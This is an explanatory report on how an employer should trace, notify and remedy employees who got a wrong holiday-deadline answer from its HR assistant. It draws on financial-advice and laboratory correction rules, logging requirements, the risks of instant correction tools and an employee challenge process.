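> On 14 January, our assistant told you that you could use your remaining holiday until 31 December 2028. That was wrong, and it was our mistake. Because your leave starts in 2027, the legal deadline is 30 April 2028. If you have made plans or decisions because of the later date, please tell the leave specialist named below and we will put that right. You can also ask for someone else to check the new date.

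Five of the 18 reply that they have acted on the old deadline. Four skipped holiday they could have taken before their leave, and the fifth has booked a trip for September 2028. According to Mondaq's *Review and remediation*, the Australian guidance is that a firm should put clients back in the position they would have been in without the failure. The simplest remedy is to let these employees keep the old deadline. If each of the five lost six days worth £150 a day, compensating them would cost £4,500. Letting them use the days later costs much less, because the company would have paid for those days anyway.

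The company could also give all 18 the old deadline, so that nobody has to prove what they decided and when.

Errors about contracts are harder to undo. Once the company has signed a contract with the wrong liability cap, it can only ask the customer for an amendment or prepare for the larger risk.

A missed referral may leave even less time. If the lawyer's sample contains the pregnant Californian employee's message, the leave specialist should get it the same day, before anyone investigates why the assistant didn't refer it.

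### How other fields recall wrong advice and results

Financial advice in Australia and laboratory testing in the United States both have written rules for correcting errors. These rules settle questions that the invented company also faces, although they don't apply to an employer's AI assistant.

*Information Sheet 259*, from the regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), explains the Australian rules, which cover personal financial advice and mortgage broking. A firm must act once it has reasonable grounds to believe that a serious breach has occurred and to suspect that the breach has cost or will cost a client money that the client could legally recover. The loss doesn't have to be large. In its first notice, the firm should describe the breach and its consequences for the client, say when the client will hear more, and explain how to complain.

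The firm must start investigating within 30 days. It has no fixed deadline for finishing, but once it finishes it must report the outcome, even to clients who lost nothing. The steps can overlap, so it can compensate clients whose cases are clear while still investigating others.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a laboratory that finds an error in a patient's reported results must promptly tell the person who ordered the test and issue a corrected report.

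| | Australian financial advice | US medical laboratories | Proposal for the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | Each affected client | Whoever ordered the test and, if applicable, the individual using the results | Everyone who received the answer or whose manager did |
| How fast | First notice within 30 days, outcome within 10 days of the investigation's end, payment within 30 days of its end | Promptly | Within five working days, or the same day if a legal deadline is running |
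| What to keep | Records that show compliance | The original and the corrected report | Both answers, the searches, the messages and the remedies |

The Australian duty arises when a loss is suspected, whereas the laboratory has to correct any error in the results. The laboratory's approach suits a first-line assistant better, because the log doesn't show which employees have acted on an answer. The company should therefore tell every employee who received the wrong answer about the error and ask whether they acted on it.

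In Australia, a firm may not have to report a breach to the regulator if, among other conditions, the breach affects no more than 10 people, costs them no more than $1,000 in total, and the firm puts it right within 60 days (Allens, *ASIC provides relief for licensees under the reportable situations regime*, 2025). The 60 days start when the breach occurs, not when the firm discovers it. For the German entry, they would end on 2 March, 25 days after the lawyer noticed the error. The company could use similar limits to decide which errors go to its general counsel, as long as it always tells the affected employees.

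### What the log must contain

Tracing 18 people took three searches, and each depended on something the company had recorded at the time. Finding the cause needs more detail.

| Recorded with each answer | What the company can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The question as typed | See which facts the employee gave and what she assumed |
| The answer as shown | Tell her exactly which sentence was wrong |
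| Entry and version | Find people who asked the same thing in other words |
| Model version and instructions | Reproduce the answer |
| Country, contract type and other facts used, such as the leave dates | Separate the eight wrong answers from the three right ones |
| Sources the search returned | Tell a search failure from a misreading |
| Date and time | Decide which version of the law applied |

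The log should also record any correction that replaced the playbook's text, or a reviewer will look for the error in the wrong place.

If the company deletes the text of routine messages after a few months, it can still trace most of the people affected, but it can no longer reproduce old answers or find the manager who asked on her team's behalf. In the German office, the agreement with any works council should allow the log to be used to find affected employees, because negotiating that permission after an error would delay telling them.

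### Finding the part that failed

If the record is complete, a developer can ask the question again under the original conditions and confirm that the assistant gives the same wrong answer. They then change one condition at a time and run each version several times.

Software can automate this kind of replay where a program can check the result. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that tries up to four small changes after a failed action, each from a copy of the original situation. It stores only the changes that a test or another checker confirms as an improvement. No such checker exists for a holiday deadline, so a lawyer has to judge each replay.

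| Result of the replay | What to repair |
|---|---|
| The answer follows the entry, but the entry is wrong | The entry |
| The answer becomes right when the developer supplies the correct entry by hand | The search or its filters |
| The answer becomes right with clearer instructions | The instructions |
| The answer is right, but a person should have handled the question | The referral triggers or the classifier |
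| The answer stays wrong whatever the developer changes around the model | The model, or a rule that refers the subject until a better one is available |

The German replay produces the deadline given in version 3, so the entry is at fault. Version 4 corrects the text, but the update was late because the entry's owner had no deputy. The company should therefore appoint a deputy for every entry and search for other entries that depend on the same law, including the one on ordinary holiday.

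It also has to rebuild whatever the software made from the old text, such as search indexes, summaries and saved answers. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested systems that process documents in advance. Without a rebuild, these systems repeated outdated facts on most items, even when the model's input included the correction.

Mistakes also need to be corrected in any notes the assistant has saved. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested two personal assistants that store mistaken claims in their notes, and found that correcting the notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two rounds of corrections reduced failures in later chats from 35.3% to 29.9% with one assistant and from 36.5% to 30.9% with the other, so most of the failures remained.

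### Why correcting one answer may not be enough

The quickest repair is to block or rewrite the answer that someone complained about. Google did this in January 2026, after the Guardian reported that Google's AI search summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without mentioning that they vary with age and sex. Google removed the summaries for the reported phrases, but a search for "lft reference range" still produced one, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026).

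The gap seems to have closed quickly. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that checks several hours after the Guardian's report found no summaries for the reworded searches either. Google disputed part of the criticism, telling Gizmodo (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, 2026) that its clinicians had found that many of the answers were not inaccurate, and that it makes "broad improvements" where context is missing. Still, a fix that blocks specific phrases protects only people who use those phrases, and employees rarely word the same question identically.

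### Instant correction tools

Some vendors offer corrections that also apply to similar questions. Checkbox (2026) does this through dashboard edits it calls AI Corrections, which take effect immediately. The software tracks what changed, when and why. The company argues that a traditional approval process is impractical because policy documents can take weeks to produce. On its product page, *Routine legal requests shouldn't need a lawyer*, Checkbox promises that each correction "sticks for every future response" and says the legal team can choose which source to trust when answers could conflict.

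These are a vendor's claims, and neither page gives figures for how often corrections are right or how often they are applied to questions they don't fit. The pages also don't mention a second approver, country limits or expiry dates for corrections, though the product may offer them.

Correcting an entry instantly is more useful when more people ask about it. Suppose approving a new entry takes two weeks. Suspending the German parental leave entry for that time would send HR four or five extra questions, which is less than two hours' work. Suspending the entries on notice periods would send specialists about 100 questions, which would take 33 hours and cost about £3,000.

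The best evidence that corrections carry over to new questions comes from medicine. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested a system that turns corrections into reusable rules. They corrected its answers to 299 questions about cancer trials and then asked it 1,201 others. Its F1 score, which falls when values are wrong or missing, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. Values also became more accurate for trials that the corrections hadn't covered, so memory alone doesn't explain the improvement.

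On one of the 31 types of question, a set of 17 about a class of cancer drugs, the system's score fell from 100% to 5.9% when it reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring type. Roy Choudhury and colleagues therefore regard expert approval of learned rules as required. Their corrections came from the answer key and were all right, whereas a busy lawyer's edits will include some mistakes.

The same thing could easily happen with the German deadline. Suppose the lawyer who found the error had used an instant correction and written, "You must use these days within 12 months of returning." That is right for the employee whose answer she was reading, but it leaves out the condition that the leave starts in 2027 or later, and employees in all three countries ask similar questions.

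| Who asks next | Deadline under the edit | Correct deadline |
|---|---|---|
| German employee on leave from October through December 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 |
| English employee on leave from February through April 2027 | 30 April 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Californian employee on leave from February through April 2027 | 30 April 2028 | None, but a cap applies |

The edit would also contradict the playbook. A question worded like the corrected one would get the 12-month deadline, while one worded differently could still get version 3. A second lawyer might then correct the same answer differently. *Decision Context* (2026) lists conflicting corrections and lost qualifiers among the problems a system for storing corrections has to solve.

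If a lawyer's correction is itself wrong, the model will probably use it anyway. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* reports that naming the question an update answered made systems much more likely to use the update, but they were nearly as likely to use such updates when the new information was false.

An edit can still take effect the same day if a second lawyer approves it first. The approver should check its scope as well as its wording. The German edit would apply only to employees of the German office whose parental leave starts in 2027 or later. Pu and colleagues' system stores such conditions with every correction and checks them before reusing it. Corrections raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 sets of computing tasks, but applying even verified ones to unsuitable tasks could reverse the gain. For example, a database query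 for people aged "at least 18" needs a different comparison from one for people "strictly above 18".

Before the edit goes live, the company should run its regression tests for all three countries, with leave dates in both 2026 and 2027. The tests take minutes and would expose all three errors in the table. The edit should expire after two weeks, and by then someone should have moved its content into the playbook entry. If nobody has, the assistant should refer matching questions to HR, because restoring the old text would bring back the original error.

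### How an employee can challenge an answer

Sampling finds only some of the errors, so employees need a way to object. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, made recommendations for government chatbots and similar tools that give legal guidance (Federal Register, 2022). It said users should be able to reach a person, report errors, and get a written record of the conversation with the date and time. Agencies should correct errors promptly and keep a public archive that explains each update. They should also consider whether relying on an answer in good faith protects someone from a penalty, and state their position prominently.

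These recommendations are for agencies dealing with the public, but most would also suit an employer. In the invented company, every direct answer could end with a button labelled "Ask a person to check this". The employee shouldn't have to explain what is wrong, because she may only suspect a mistake. The button would send the question, the answer and the entry version to a specialist who neither wrote nor approved the entry. It wouldn't send a copy to her line manager.

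An employee who challenges an answer should get a written reply from a named person within five working days. If she has to decide something sooner, the company could extend its own deadlines until it replies. It can't extend deadlines set by a court or a statute, so those cases need an answer the same day. If 1% of the 1,500 direct answers given each month led to a challenge, specialists would have 15 to handle, which would take about five hours.

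If she still disagrees, the reply should explain how to file a grievance and where to get independent advice. She should also be able to download the conversation, since an adviser will need to see exactly what she asked and what the assistant answered.

When an employee successfully challenges an answer, others may well have received the same one. ASIC expects firms to look for affected clients without waiting for complaints, according to Mondaq. If a German employee successfully challenges a deadline in March, the company should search the log as it did in February and offer the same remedy to affected employees who never complained.
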